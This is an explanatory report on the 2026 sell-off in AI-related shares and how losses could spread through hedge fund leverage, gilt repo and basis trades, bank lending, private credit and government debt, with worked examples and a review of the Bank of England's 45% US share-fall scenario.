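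The selling was faster in November. Morgan Stanley's clients cut their risk in the first week of the month at the fastest pace in more than ten years, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds cut equity risk at fastest pace in a decade*. American long-short funds, which hold some shares and sell others short, reduced their net leverage by five percentage points in one day, to 42%. At Goldman Sachs, the gross leverage of similar funds fell by 8.7 percentage points that week, to 207.5%.

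These changes are smaller than they sound, and falling prices cause some of them without any selling. The table shows a hypothetical fund whose leverage starts close to the reported figures. The shares it holds fall by 4% and those it has sold short fall by 2%.

| | Own money | Shares held | Shares sold short | Gross leverage | Net leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 100.0 | 132.0 | 85.0 | 217% | 47% |
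| After the fall, without trading | 96.4 | 126.7 | 83.3 | 218% | 45% |
| After closing some positions | 96.4 | 120.5 | 80.0 | 208% | 42% |

Net leverage falls by two points in the second row although the fund has not traded. But the fall in prices does not reduce gross leverage, so the drop in gross leverage at Goldman Sachs' clients is better evidence that funds closed positions. In the example, the fund sells 6.2 of the 126.7 it holds in shares, or about 5%, and buys back 3.3 of what it had sold short. The fastest cut in a decade may therefore have meant selling about 5% of the average fund's shares, though some funds would have sold far more and others none.

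Morgan Stanley also found that the gross value of long-short funds' positions had dropped 10.7% since late June. The S&P 500 was probably at about the same level in early November as in late June, so a general fall in prices does not explain the drop. Losses on chip shares could explain part of it, and the rest would be positions that funds had closed, some of them months before the worst week. Funds that had already sold in July and October had less to sell on 20 November, which may have made that day's fall smaller.

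By 23 November, Goldman Sachs' traders put hedge fund leverage at its lowest in five years, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund leverage hits five-year low amid AI selloff*. The Bank and the Federal Reserve both described hedge fund leverage as high that month, but the traders were writing only about share positions in the latest weeks.

JPMorgan's analysts were less convinced that the selling was over. They judged that hedge funds still had larger positions than usual for the end of a severe sell-off, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff*. Goldman Sachs found that other large investors had also kept most of their shares.

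### Forced and voluntary sales

A prime broker can see that a client has sold, but its published totals do not show why. A fund may sell because its lender has made a margin call, because its own rules require it, or because its manager has changed his mind about AI. The effect on prices that day is the same, but a manager who is free to choose can stop selling when shares look cheap.

The most direct evidence of forced selling comes from Asia. In early November, Hedgeweek's *Asia hedge funds hit by AI selloff* reported that the fall had led to margin calls and forced liquidations at funds there. This is credible because funds specialising in Asia lost 9.4% on average in October, and some lost much more. If a fund with the average loss had a rule to halve its positions after losing 10% of its own money, it would have been close to that limit.

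Yet the gross leverage of Asian long-short funds among Morgan Stanley's clients was only 124% after the first week of November. At that level, a typical fund is unlikely to get a margin call. The calls probably went to a minority of funds that had much larger debts, or had most of their money in a few shares that fell sharply.

The selling in Goldman Sachs's October figures looks more voluntary than forced. Hedge funds sold shares in technology, industrial and materials companies, but bought shares in healthcare, property and consumer businesses. They also bought index products while reducing their holdings of individual companies. A fund that urgently needs cash for its broker does not usually buy other shares at the same time. But these are totals for many funds, so some could have been buying freely while others sold under pressure.

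In October, funds sold $4 of shares they already owned for every $1 of shares they sold short, so they were mainly getting out of positions, not betting on a further fall. Both a nervous manager and one facing a margin call would do this.

In the first week of November, multi-strategy and quantitative funds bought back shares they had sold short, while funds that pick shares by studying companies did most of the selling. Buying back short positions during a fall is a sign that funds are reducing both their long and short positions, as they did in August 2007. Multi-strategy funds divide their money among many teams and often cut a team's positions after it loses around 5%. A team that reaches its limit must accept the cut even if the fund has plenty of cash and its broker has no concerns. Thoelcke (2026), in *Is the AI Trade Broken, or Did Hedge Funds Just Get Squeezed?*, cited a journalist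 who had covered hedge funds for 16 years and had never seen a day like one that week.

Trend-following funds, which the industry calls commodity trading advisers, also sold because of rules in their computer models, and probably not because their lenders required it. Goldman Sachs estimated that they sold $57 billion of shares in the month to late November, and by the end of that period were betting that American shares would fall. The Bank had warned of something close to this in July, when it mentioned momentum-driven positions. Other hedge funds moved the same way, and by late November they were betting against shares that had recently done well, for the first time since April 2025, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds turn bearish on momentum stocks as AI selloff deepens*.

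Leveraged ETFs had the least choice about selling. On 5 November the Nasdaq 100, an index of the largest companies on the Nasdaq exchange, fell 6.4%. Unless investors put in new money, an ETF that promised three times the index's daily return had to sell shares or reduce its swaps by about 38% of its net assets at the start of the day. When Nvidia fell 13.8% on 20 November, an ETF that promised double Nvidia's daily return had to sell about 28% of its starting net assets on the same basis.

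It is uncertain how much of the fall this selling caused, but the reported sales were small compared with the losses. The Nasdaq 100's 6.4% fall on 5 November cost shareholders $2.5 trillion, so its companies had been worth about $39 trillion before that day. By 20 November the index was 19.8% below its peak, a loss of roughly $8 trillion. The hedge fund and trend-following sales that brokers quantified total about $77 billion.

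Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen estimated in a 2021 paper on the "inelastic markets hypothesis" that each $1 investors move into or out of shares changes the market's value by about $5. At that rate, $77 billion of sales would have reduced share values by about $385 billion, or about 5% of the loss. The true effect was probably larger, because the $77 billion excludes sales by leveraged ETFs and much of the hedge funds' selling in November, and because selling quickly and in only a few chip companies moves prices further. Even if the effect was several times as large, most of the fall would still have come from investors deciding that AI companies were worth less.

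The slow recovery also suggests that forced selling was not the main cause of the fall. When it is, prices should recover once the selling stops, as they did within days in 2007 and within weeks in 2024. By 27 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite had recovered only about 30% of its losses since its record high, and a week later it was at nearly the same level.

In its own cautious account, published on 26 November, the Bank found that weaknesses it had already identified had amplified some market moves, but that stress in one market had done little damage in others and the UK financial system had been resilient. The Bank would probably not have written this if a large UK prime broker had just suffered a loss like Credit Suisse's in 2021. It did not estimate how much of the fall in AI shares came from hedge funds' selling, or say how much of that selling lenders had forced.

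### Who lost, and why the fall paused

Ordinary shareholders bore most of the losses because they own most of the shares. Hedge funds lost more than 3% on average in the week to 20 November, and were down 4% for the month. The Nasdaq Composite fell 10% that week, so for most funds the hedges and earlier sales had limited their losses. Companies that rent out computing power for AI did worst. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius fell by half or more within a month of the market's record high, about as far as ViacomCBS fell in 2021.

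On Monday 23 November, American shares had their best day since April 2025. The S&P 500 gained 5.6% over the week, according to KSL's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026). Nvidia had reinstated Huang by the end of that week. Goldman Sachs also estimated from its models that trend-following funds had already done most of their selling in the United States and would buy if prices rose.

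The Bank of Japan had helped the market in 2024, but no central bank did so this time. A Federal Reserve governor had even suggested that the Fed consider raising interest rates by half a percentage point in December. In China and Hong Kong, state-backed buying pushed up share prices and led hedge funds to close bets against local shares, but this did little to help American chip companies.

Shares did not fully recover during the pause. 24/7 Wall St. calculated that the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index had lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Technology shares fell sharply again on 4 December. Xinhua reported the Nasdaq Composite at 24,187 that day, about 12% below its October record.

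## How losses on shares could reach government bonds, credit and banks

The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 did little damage outside the stock market. But in November the Bank of England warned that in a more severe shock, losses on shares could lead international investors to cut their leverage in other markets, including government bonds (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat to Financial Stability*, 2026). Losses could also reach the banks that lend to hedge funds, and the companies and governments that need to borrow.

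The evidence for these links varies. In the table, a link is "observed" if it has already happened in markets, "reported" if firms told the Bank in an exercise that they would act that way, and "conjectured" if it is based on reasoning or models.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Funds that lose money on shares sell government bonds | conjectured |
| Funds that lose money on one government's bonds cut their positions in another's | observed in autumn 2026 |
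| A failing fund causes losses at its prime brokers | observed in 2021, when Archegos collapsed |
| Banks cut their repo lending, and funds close the positions it paid for | reported |
| Falling AI shares raise companies' borrowing costs | conjectured |
| Weaker hopes for AI-led growth lower the price of government bonds | conjectured |

### Why a fund might sell gilts after losing on shares

Suppose a hedge fund with £1 billion of its own money holds £3 billion of shares and £5 billion of gilts, so its leverage is 8. If the shares fall by 10%, the fund loses £300 million and its leverage rises to 11. To return to 8, it has to sell £2.1 billion of assets. The manager may choose to sell gilts, which are usually easier to sell quickly and have not just fallen in price. There would then be £2.1 billion of extra sales in the gilt market, even though there had been no bad news about gilts.

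The Bank of England found from transaction and survey data that many hedge funds are active in both gilts and shares, but it did not publish how many or the size of their holdings. The risk depends heavily on which funds they are, because a small number of hedge funds accounted for more than 90% of net borrowing against gilts in late 2025, according to Finadium's *BoE stability report highlights gilt repo, flags future leverage ratio changes*. If those few funds also have large leveraged positions in shares, a sharp fall in chip companies' share prices could disturb the gilt market. The risk is much smaller if they trade mostly bonds and the overlap is among smaller funds.

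A fund might sell fewer gilts than the example suggests. Investors often buy government bonds when shares fall sharply. If that raised the value of the fund's gilts by 2%, the fund would gain £100 million and would need to sell £1.4 billion of assets instead of £2.1 billion. In a multi-strategy fund, each team usually has its own loss limit, so losses on shares lead first to sales of shares. The fund would cut its bond positions only if the losses threatened the whole firm or it needed cash urgently.

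Hedge funds have recently sold gilts because of losses elsewhere, but those losses were on bonds, not shares. In September and October 2026, funds lost money on concentrated positions in French government debt, and some managers responded by cutting positions in other markets, including gilt repo, according to Hedgeweek. Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund trade unwinds amplify French bond market rout* reported that the funds' selling made the fall in French bonds worse. Lenders do not seem to have forced the sales by withdrawing credit, since Hedgeweek's *French repo market remains stable despite hedge fund bond sell-off* found little disturbance in French short-term funding. In another episode in the second half of 2026, a sell-off that began in euro markets made funds unwind positions in UK interest rates, some of which they later started to rebuild, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds begin rebuilding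 sterling rates positions*.

Losses can spread more easily between bond markets than from shares to bonds, because the funds with the highest leverage in gilts also have large repo positions in other government bonds. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor, was referring to this kind of spillover when she told CNBC in October that "the source of the shocks are bond markets" (HedgeCo.Net, *Bank of England's Breeden Warned Hedge Funds' Growing Bond-Market Role Raises Spillover Risk*, 2026).

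The autumn fall in AI shares was only a mild test of whether losses on shares spread to bonds. Hedge funds lost a little over 3% on average in the worst week, so few would have needed to sell bonds to survive.

### The basis trade

Much of hedge funds' borrowing against gilts funds relative value trades, which try to profit from small differences between the prices of similar assets. A popular example is the cash-futures basis trade, in which a fund buys gilts and sells gilt futures, which are contracts to deliver gilts at an agreed price on a later date. The trade makes money when the futures price is higher than the cost of buying the gilts and financing them until delivery.

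Suppose a fund buys £1 billion of gilts and borrows the whole price through repo. It sells futures on the same gilts and puts up £20 million of margin at the futures exchange. If the price gap is 0.1% after financing costs, the fund earns £1 million by the delivery date three months later, a 5% return on the £20 million it put in. Changes in interest rates hardly affect the profit, because a similar gain on the futures offsets any loss on the gilts.

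The fund cannot raise much cash by closing this trade, because it has to use the £1 billion from selling the gilts to repay the repo loan and recovers only the £20 million of margin. It therefore sells £50 of gilts for every £1 it raises to cover losses on shares. A manager who understands this would look for cash elsewhere first. But if the fund has nothing else to sell, even a modest loss on shares could lead to very large gilt sales.

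These sales would hurt other funds with the same trade. A fund that closes its position sells gilts and buys back futures, which makes gilts cheaper relative to futures. If the gap widened by another 0.5%, a second fund with a £1 billion position would lose £5 million, or a quarter of its £20 million. It would recover the money if it could wait until the delivery date, but it might face a margin call before then.

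Even a rise in gilt prices can leave the fund short of cash. If gilts and futures both rose by 3% because investors were fleeing shares, the fund would owe the exchange £30 million in cash on its futures. Its gilts would be worth £30 million more, but it could turn that gain into cash only by borrowing more against them or selling some. A fund that had just lost its spare cash on shares might struggle to pay.

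The Bank of England found that hedge funds' repo loans had an average maturity of around 10 to 20 days, and that many lasted a week or less. Market participants told the Bank that funds like the flexibility of short loans, but funds must keep asking lenders to renew them. If loans fell due evenly over 30 days, an average of 15, funds would have to renew about £20 billion of their £85 billion of net gilt borrowing every week.

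The Bank put the average for liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which pension schemes use to match the value of their assets to the pensions they have promised, at 80 to 110 days. If repayments are again assumed to be even, LDI funds would have to renew only about 4% of their borrowing in a week, which gives them much more time to find another lender or arrange an orderly sale.

Borrowing against gilts approached £100 billion in November 2025, the highest level since the Bank began tracking it in 2017, according to City AM's *Bank of England sounds alarm on leveraged hedge fund bond bets*. Insurance Journal noted that funds might have to sell gilts in a fire sale if this financing suddenly dried up. Whether such a sale happens depends largely on the banks.

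### Banks as lenders to hedge funds

By early 2026, UK banks were lending hedge funds a net total of roughly £200 billion to £270 billion through repo against government bonds in all currencies. In 2022 and 2023, hedge funds had lent more to the banks through repo than they had borrowed. Most of the growth since then has been in loans against US, UK and euro area bonds.

Banks are unlikely to lose more than a small part of the money they lend to hedge funds against government bonds, because they hold the bonds as security. If every hedge fund failed at once and the banks sold the bonds for 2% less than they had lent, they would lose about £5 billion on £250 billion of loans. Loans and swaps on shares are riskier for a bank because share prices can fall much further in a few days. The risk is especially high when a fund has concentrated its money in a few companies, as Archegos did.

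Bank of England staff have found some signs of higher risk among hedge funds, using large banks' estimates of how likely their clients are to default. Hedge funds based in offshore financial centres were riskier by this measure than other non-bank clients active in UK markets, and the estimates for the riskiest of these funds had risen over time. The pattern was clearest for funds linked to the Cayman Islands, but so many hedge funds register there that location is a poor guide to any particular fund.

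Banks could do more harm by tightening their terms than by losing money. A prime broker that loses money on one client, or fears that it will, may ask all its hedge fund clients for more collateral. In repo, it can raise the haircut, which is the gap between the value of the bonds and the loan made against them. Many hedge funds borrow against gilts with no haircut, so even a small one would be a large change for them.

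Losses on shares could force a hedge fund to sell more gilts. Suppose a fund has a £10 billion basis trade with no haircut, a futures margin of 2%, and £100 million of spare cash. When its repo loans fall due, the bank asks for a 2% haircut, which would be £200 million on the whole position. If the fund sells £2.5 billion of gilts and closes the matching futures, it needs only £150 million for the haircut on the rest. The futures margin it gets back covers £50 million of that, and its spare cash covers the other £100 million. If it had already lost the spare cash on AI shares, it would have to sell £5 billion of gilts.

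The best evidence about how firms would behave comes from the Bank's first system-wide exploratory scenario (SWES), completed in November 2024. The Bank asked banks, hedge funds, pension funds and other firms how they would respond to the same hypothetical market shock, then worked out how their actions would combine. In the scenario, investors who needed cash withdrew it from money market funds and other funds, which then had to sell assets. Banks worried that borrowers might fail, so they shortened repo loans, raised haircuts and became choosier about borrowers.

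The Bank also asked hedge funds and LDI funds what they would do if dealers offered less repo. Many said they would have to close positions they had financed with repo. The firms know their own cash reserves and contracts, so their answers are better evidence than outsiders' guesses. But they were describing what they intended to do in a hypothetical crisis. In a real one, a manager might find another lender, or panic and sell more than planned.

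Since the exercise, hedge funds have gone from being net lenders of cash in gilt repo to net borrowers, and they now own more gilts. A similar cut in lending would therefore probably force them to sell more gilts than the exercise suggested.

It could also remove some of the buyers of gilts. In 2022, when LDI funds had to sell gilts, hedge funds seem to have bought some of them. By 2026 both groups were borrowing heavily against medium-maturity gilts. A hedge fund can still buy from an LDI fund that has a problem of its own, but if banks cut lending to both groups, they may sell the same bonds at the same time.

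### What happened to gilts in spring 2026

Events in spring 2026 tested whether the gilt market could absorb heavy selling by hedge funds. Many funds had bet that central banks would cut interest rates. The conflict in the Middle East raised energy prices and made cuts less likely, so the funds lost money and reduced their positions in UK, US and European government bonds.

Hedge funds' net borrowing in gilt repo fell by around 40%, from £100 billion at the time of the December report to about £60 billion by mid-April. Bailey said in July that most of the fall came in the five weeks after the conflict began, although the decline had started earlier. Net borrowing rose again from the end of May, reaching around £85 billion by late June.

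The Bank of England compared this episode with the liability-driven investment (LDI) crisis of autumn 2022. In that crisis, a sharp rise in long-term gilt yields led to large margin calls for pension schemes and LDI funds. They sold gilts to raise cash, which lowered prices and led to more margin calls, until the Bank began buying gilts. In the table, hedge funds' net sales in spring 2026 equal 100.

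| | Spring 2026 | Autumn 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Main sellers | hedge funds | pension funds and insurers |
| Net gilt sales | 100 | about 50, before the Bank stepped in |
| Interest rate risk of the gilts sold | 100 | about 80 |
| Period of the sales | a month | a week |
| Margin calls on interest rate derivatives | about £0.4 billion, from 27 February to 9 March | about £13 billion |
| Emergency gilt purchases by the Bank | no | yes |

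The third row shows how much the value of the gilts would change if yields moved by 0.01 percentage points. Pension funds and insurers sold mostly longer-dated gilts, so each pound of their sales passed about 60% more interest rate risk to the buyer than hedge funds' sales did in 2026. They also sold gilts about twice as fast, so they sold interest rate risk about three times as fast.

The gap in margin calls is even larger, but it understates the pressure on hedge funds. The £0.4 billion is an estimate for all non-bank sectors together. Insurers, pension funds and LDI funds gained on their inflation swaps as inflation rose, which offset larger calls on hedge funds. The estimate also covers less than two weeks, but hedge funds went on selling for longer. Even so, long-term interest rates moved much less than in 2022 and pension schemes were less exposed to them, so there was far less pressure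 to sell.

Some hedge funds also helped the market cope by buying alongside asset managers, insurers and pension funds. It helped too that LDI funds held larger reserves of cash and other liquid assets than in 2022, partly because regulators had required them to. Dealers could sell gilts on to buyers quickly, so they still had room to take on more.

Most importantly, banks and other lenders kept lending. Money market funds, which hold cash for companies and investors and lend it for short periods, increased their net repo lending to a record. Repo rates stayed close to the Bank's interest rate except around the end of reporting periods, when they usually rise. The gap between buying and selling prices for gilts widened, but by less than in 2022 or in the "dash for cash" of March 2020, when investors around the world sold even safe assets to raise money.

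The spring episode is good evidence that the gilt market can handle large hedge fund sales when they are gradual and funding is plentiful. It is weaker evidence about what would happen after a crash in shares, because share prices fell only briefly, so most funds did not have heavy losses on shares while they were selling gilts. The repo market also did not come under the strain that firms had described in the SWES.

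The basis trade was not tested much either. Funds mainly closed bets on short-term interest rates, and the number of open gilt futures contracts stayed high, which suggests that funds kept most of their basis trades. A shock that made lenders raise haircuts would affect these trades directly and might force funds to close them much faster than they closed their interest rate bets.

### AI companies' debt

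Falling AI shares could make it more expensive for companies to borrow even if hedge funds sold no bonds. This link matters more now because AI companies are borrowing so much. The Bank of England estimated in November that bond issues by the largest technology companies would more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion, according to Morningstar. That is about 8% of the bonds investment-grade companies were expected to issue. The AI industry, including chip makers and data centre operators, was borrowing more than the UK government.

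The industry also relies on riskier kinds of debt, including high-yield bonds, which are issued by companies with weaker credit ratings. By July, AI companies had issued 41% of new US high-yield bonds in 2026, excluding those that replaced old debt, although they made up only 1% of one leading index of such bonds at the end of 2025. Morgan Stanley expected lenders of all kinds to provide about $1.75 trillion for data centres between 2026 and 2028, including $700 billion from private credit.

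A company's share price affects its borrowing in two main ways. First, a company can sell new shares instead of borrowing, as Alphabet did in the second quarter of 2026 when it raised just under $85 billion, but a lower share price makes this less attractive. To raise $20 billion, a company has to issue 100 million new shares at a price of $200, but 200 million at $100, which leaves its existing shareholders with a smaller part of the business. It may decide to borrow instead, just when lenders have become more cautious.

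Lenders also treat a company's market value as a sign of how safe their money is. If a company owes $10 billion and its shares are worth $40 billion, the business could lose 80% of its value before the lenders lost anything. If the shares fell to $10 billion, that margin would shrink to 50%, and lenders would probably ask for a higher interest rate. If the company had to refinance all $10 billion at a rate two percentage points higher, it would pay an extra $200 million a year.

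This is less of a problem for the biggest technology companies, most of which have little debt for their size and very high credit ratings. But they have been spending more of the cash they earn, so they now depend more on lenders. The ECB noted in November that AI companies' debts were still growing. Data centre operators with large debts and few customers are more exposed.

It is hard to judge how much technology companies owe because they keep some of their commitments off their balance sheets. For example, a separate company may borrow to build a data centre while a technology company promises to rent it or guarantees part of the debt. The Bank put the combined total of the largest technology companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. Much of that sum is not ordinary debt, but the companies would have to honour many of the commitments even if AI earned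 less than they hoped.

The loans may also outlast the equipment. Much of the debt runs for more than ten years and has paid for data centre buildings, which can lose value if they can't accommodate newer chips. JPMorgan estimated that AI chips alone might need over $2 trillion of funding in the next five years. Few investors want to make loans as short as a chip's life, so either the companies must refinance often or the lenders must accept collateral that will wear out before the loan ends.

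The growth in AI companies' debt is well documented, but its effect on other borrowers is uncertain. In July the Bank of England saw little evidence that AI companies were making it harder for other businesses or governments to borrow. By November it thought the scale of AI financing might be helping to push up global real interest rates. That would raise everyone's borrowing costs before any crash.

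### Weak points in private credit

Private credit funds could pass on losses because they lend both to AI projects and to ordinary businesses. The OECD estimated that the share of private credit going to AI investment rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. These funds also have many loans to software companies, which could lose customers if AI succeeds. Losses on software loans and on data centres would probably not peak at the same time, so a fund with both has some protection.

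Borrowers in this market often have large debts. The typical UK company backed by the private equity or private credit managers in the Bank's second SWES owed about six times its annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. At that ratio, a company earning £20 million would owe £120 million. If its interest rate rose by one percentage point, it would pay another £1.2 million a year, or 6% of its earnings.

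Some borrowers have already put off payments by extending loans or adding unpaid interest to what they owe. This helps a sound company through a bad year, but it can also hide a failing company's losses. Because private loans rarely trade, investors may not find out what the loans are worth until a borrower defaults.

Some private credit funds for wealthy individuals in the United States have had more withdrawal requests than they could meet. These funds usually let investors take out no more than 5% of the fund each quarter. The limit protects the fund from having to sell loans in a hurry, but it can encourage investors who expect a rush to ask for their money before they need it. If investors ask for 15% of the fund, for example, and the fund pays each of them a third of their request, an investor who wants $1 million has to ask for $3 million.

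UK businesses have some protection. In the first data from the second SWES, funds that let investors withdraw money regularly held just under a quarter of UK private credit investment. About half of the private equity and private credit funds had borrowed little or nothing against their assets. Only around 5% of the private credit debt was due for repayment before the end of 2027, so most borrowers would have time to recover from a short shock before they had to refinance, though a long one would be harder to withstand.

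Banks lend to private credit funds and sometimes to the companies those funds lend to, so banks can lose money too. Some UK banks lost money when Market Financial Solutions, First Brands and Tricolor failed. Those failures are evidence that private credit can hurt banks, but they were unrelated to a fall in AI shares.

### Government debt and hopes for AI

Investors expect AI to make economies grow faster, which would make government debts easier to carry. If a fall in AI shares came with doubts about that growth, government bonds might fall as well. The reasoning starts from the ratio of a government's debt to GDP, the yearly output of the economy. Interest adds to the debt and growth adds to GDP. If the government borrows only to pay interest, next year's ratio is:

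this year's ratio × (1 + interest rate) / (1 + growth rate)

The table starts from a debt of 100% of GDP and applies this formula for ten years. Both rates include inflation.

| Interest rate | Growth rate | Debt after ten years, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0% | 4.0% | 100 |
| 4.0% | 3.0% | 110 |
| 4.5% | 3.0% | 116 |
| 3.5% | 3.0% | 105 |

If growth turns out one percentage point lower, debt rises to 110% of GDP. Worried investors might then demand a higher interest rate, as in the third row, which would raise debt further. Slower growth would also reduce tax revenue, so the government would probably have to borrow more than the formula assumes.

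Interest rates could instead fall, because companies would need less money for data centres. That would remove some of the upward pressure on real interest rates that the Bank described in November. In the last row of the table, a lower interest rate offsets about half of the damage from slower growth. Investors selling shares might also buy government bonds for safety. The Bank thinks bond prices could fall, particularly in countries whose growth depends heavily on AI, but past share crashes give good reason to expect them to rise at first.

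The effect would also take time to reach government budgets, because a government pays the higher rate only on new bonds, including those that replace maturing ones. The delay would be especially long in the UK, where the average government bond has a longer life than in most other rich countries. But bond prices can fall as soon as investors change their forecasts. The IMF estimates that investors who react more readily to prices, including investment funds, foreigners and households, now hold at least half of the government debt of the US, Japan, the euro area and the UK. If some of them have borrowed to buy this debt, an early fall in prices could lead to the forced sales that the Bank fears in gilts.

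Bond prices fell in autumn 2026, but probably not because of losses on shares. In October, yields on ten-year and thirty-year US government bonds reached their highest levels since 2002, and gilt yields reached their highest in decades, according to HedgeCo.Net. Most of the fall in AI shares came later.

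## The Bank's model of a 45% fall in US shares

The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 was mild compared with the one Bank staff modelled for the July report. In their scenario, investors decide that AI will raise productivity and profits less than they had expected, and US shares fall by 45% over six quarters. The Bank estimated that this would lower UK GDP by 2.2 percentage points, and concluded that UK banks could cope.

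### The scenario and its result

The fall works out at about 9.5% a quarter. The S&P 500 fell 49% over ten quarters after the dot-com bubble. In the financial crisis it fell 57% in roughly the same time as in the scenario.

The scenario is best understood as a general fall in American shares that begins with disappointment about AI, because AI companies could not easily cause a 45% fall by themselves. They make up about half of the S&P 500, so if the other half held its value, AI shares would have to fall by 90%. If the other half fell by 20%, AI shares would still have to fall by 70%.

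Staff also assumed a lasting fall in the dollar and a rise of 3.5 percentage points in corporate credit spreads, the extra interest companies pay compared with governments. The table converts the Bank's breakdown of the damage into percentage points of UK GDP.

| Cause | Share of the effect | Percentage points of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Higher credit spreads | about 50% | 1.1 |
| Lower share prices | about 36% | 0.8 |
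| Everything else | about 14% | 0.3 |

The Bank did not break down the last row, which presumably includes the weaker dollar. Bailey told the Treasury Committee in July that the UK economy had grown by around 1.5% a year for the past 17 years. At that rate, the total loss equals about a year and a half of growth.

The estimate depends more on credit spreads than on share prices. Without a rise in spreads, the loss would be roughly 1.1 points instead of 2.2. Spreads were low by historical standards in July, so they had plenty of room to rise. But a fall in shares doesn't have to come with a credit squeeze this severe. If the effects are proportional, a 10% fall in US shares that left spreads unchanged would cause a UK loss of only about 0.2 points through share prices. That may help explain why the Bank was not more alarmed by the autumn sell-off.

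### Why the UK suffers when it has few AI companies

Britain's main share indices contain few AI companies, but the S&P 500 accounts for about half the value of the world's stock markets. A large fall in the index would make investors everywhere less willing to take risks. British companies would then find it harder to sell new shares or borrow, even if they had nothing to do with AI. British households and pension funds also own American shares, and people who feel poorer tend to spend less.

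Suppose a British company earns £12 million a year before interest and tax, and has to refinance £100 million of debt. At an interest rate of 6%, it pays £6 million a year, so its earnings cover its interest twice. If its credit spread rises by 3.5 percentage points and nothing else changes, it pays £9.5 million, and its earnings cover its interest 1.3 times. The Bank considers companies to be at higher risk of failure when their earnings cover their interest less than 1.5 times. The company would probably put off investment and might cut jobs.

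A calculation in the July report, separate from the AI scenario, gives an idea of how widely companies might be affected. In 2025, companies with interest cover below 1.5 owed around 29% of UK corporate debt. Staff projected that this share would reach about 48% by 2028 if energy prices stayed high and borrowing costs rose by a further three percentage points. The projection includes an energy shock, but its rise in borrowing costs is similar to the one in the AI scenario.

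The higher rates would take time to reach most companies because they apply only to new borrowing and floating-rate loans. According to the Bank, about 5% of UK companies' investment-grade bonds were due for repayment in the rest of 2026, and 36% by 2030. For private credit, the figures were 12% and 82%. A six-month credit squeeze would therefore do much less harm than a three-year one, and companies that borrow from private credit funds would be affected first.

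The Bank's scenario is harsher for British investors because it assumes that the dollar falls. In many past crises the dollar rose as people looked for safety, which reduced foreign owners' losses on American shares. If US shares fall by 45%, a £100 holding falls to £55 at an unchanged exchange rate. It would be worth about £60 if the dollar rose by 10% against the pound, but only about £50 if the dollar fell by 10%. The Bank did not say how far the dollar falls in its scenario. A weaker dollar also hurts British exporters to the United States, although it makes oil cheaper in pounds.

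### Why the Bank thinks UK banks could cope

The Bank based its conclusion about banks on a comparison of the scenario with two earlier stress tests, both of which the banks had come through. It found that the scenario's economic damage fell within what both tests had covered. The table compares the scenario with the more recent test.

| | AI scenario | 2025 stress test |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in US shares | 45% | 57% |
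| UK GDP | 2.2 points lower | shrinks by 4.6% in a year at worst |
| Peak UK unemployment | not given | 8.5% |
| Peak UK inflation | not given | 10% |
| Peak oil price | not given | $160 a barrel |

The 4.6% figure is a fall in GDP, while the AI scenario's figure is a shortfall from expected GDP. If the economy would otherwise have grown by 1.5%, a 4.6% contraction leaves it about six points smaller than expected, nearly three times the loss in the AI scenario.

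In the 2025 test, the major banks' combined core capital ratio fell by 3.5 percentage points, reaching its low point in the first year, according to TechRound. The same fall from the 14.2% they had early in 2026 would leave them with 10.7%, still far above the test's 6.2% minimum and close to the roughly 11% that the FPC wants the system to have in ordinary times. The FPC kept that benchmark in November, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026).

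Other measures support the Bank's view. The major banks were earning an annual return of about 15% on shareholders' money early in 2026, and profits absorb losses before capital does. In May, their liquid assets were 142% of the cash they would expect to lose in 30 days of stress. Smaller banks had more capital and liquid assets relative to their size and needs. Their core capital ratio was 19.0% in the autumn of 2025, and their liquid assets were 277% of expected cash losses then and 272% in May. In November the committee still judged the banking system well capitalised, with few bad loans.

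The 2025 test, however, assumed a fall in the world's supply of goods and energy that pushes up inflation and makes central banks raise interest rates (Bank of England, 2025). A crash in AI shares would be more likely to reduce spending and inflation, and central banks would probably cut rates. Lower rates help borrowers to repay but tend to reduce what banks earn on their lending. The 2024 test, which Bank staff ran with their own models instead of asking the banks for projections, is useful here because it examined two recessions, one with rising interest rates and one with falling rates.

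By late 2026 a crash while interest rates stayed high had become more plausible. The ECB noted in November that the major central banks were tightening policy because of higher energy prices, and that markets expected further rate increases. If central banks felt unable to cut rates after a fall in shares, the economy would lose one of its usual sources of support. The Bank did not say how much its AI scenario relies on lower rates.

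Past tests may also miss new connections between borrowers. According to the Bank of England, the committee asked firms in June to keep their stress tests up to date, including their assumptions about which asset prices fall together. Suppose a bank lends to a chip maker, an electricity supplier and a data centre owner, each with a 5% chance of default. The chance that all three default is 1 in 8,000 if the defaults are unrelated, but it could be closer to 1 in 20 if all three borrowers depend on the same few technology companies continuing to spend.

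### A slow fall and a fast one

The scenario is less informative about hedge funds, because a fall that takes six quarters gives them time to sell. The table shows what happens to funds that each start with 100 of their own money. In the second column, share prices fall by 9.5% a quarter and the fund sells enough at the end of each quarter to return to its original leverage. In the third, prices fall by 45% before the fund can sell anything.

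| Leverage | Own money left after a slow fall | Own money left after a sudden fall | Lenders' loss after a sudden fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 13 | 0 | 35 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 80 |

The funds do very badly in both cases, but their lenders lose money only if the fall is sudden. The American market has never fallen by 45% in a few days. But a small group of shares can fall that fast, as ViacomCBS shares did in 2021, and the Bank worries most about funds with concentrated positions.

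Even in the slow fall, the fund with leverage of 3 has to sell about three quarters of its shares, but it can spread the sales over 18 months, which gives other investors time to buy. The calculations leave out any effect of the fund's selling on prices. That simplification is much more reasonable over 18 months than over a week.

A decline that looks smooth from quarter to quarter can hide a much sharper fall within a single week. Suppose the market drops by 20% in a few days, then recovers half of that by the end of the quarter. The quarterly figures would show a fall of 10%, close to the one in the scenario. But a fund with leverage of 3 whose broker requires a 25% margin would have received a margin call after a fall of about 11%. It might have sold near the bottom and then missed much of the recovery.

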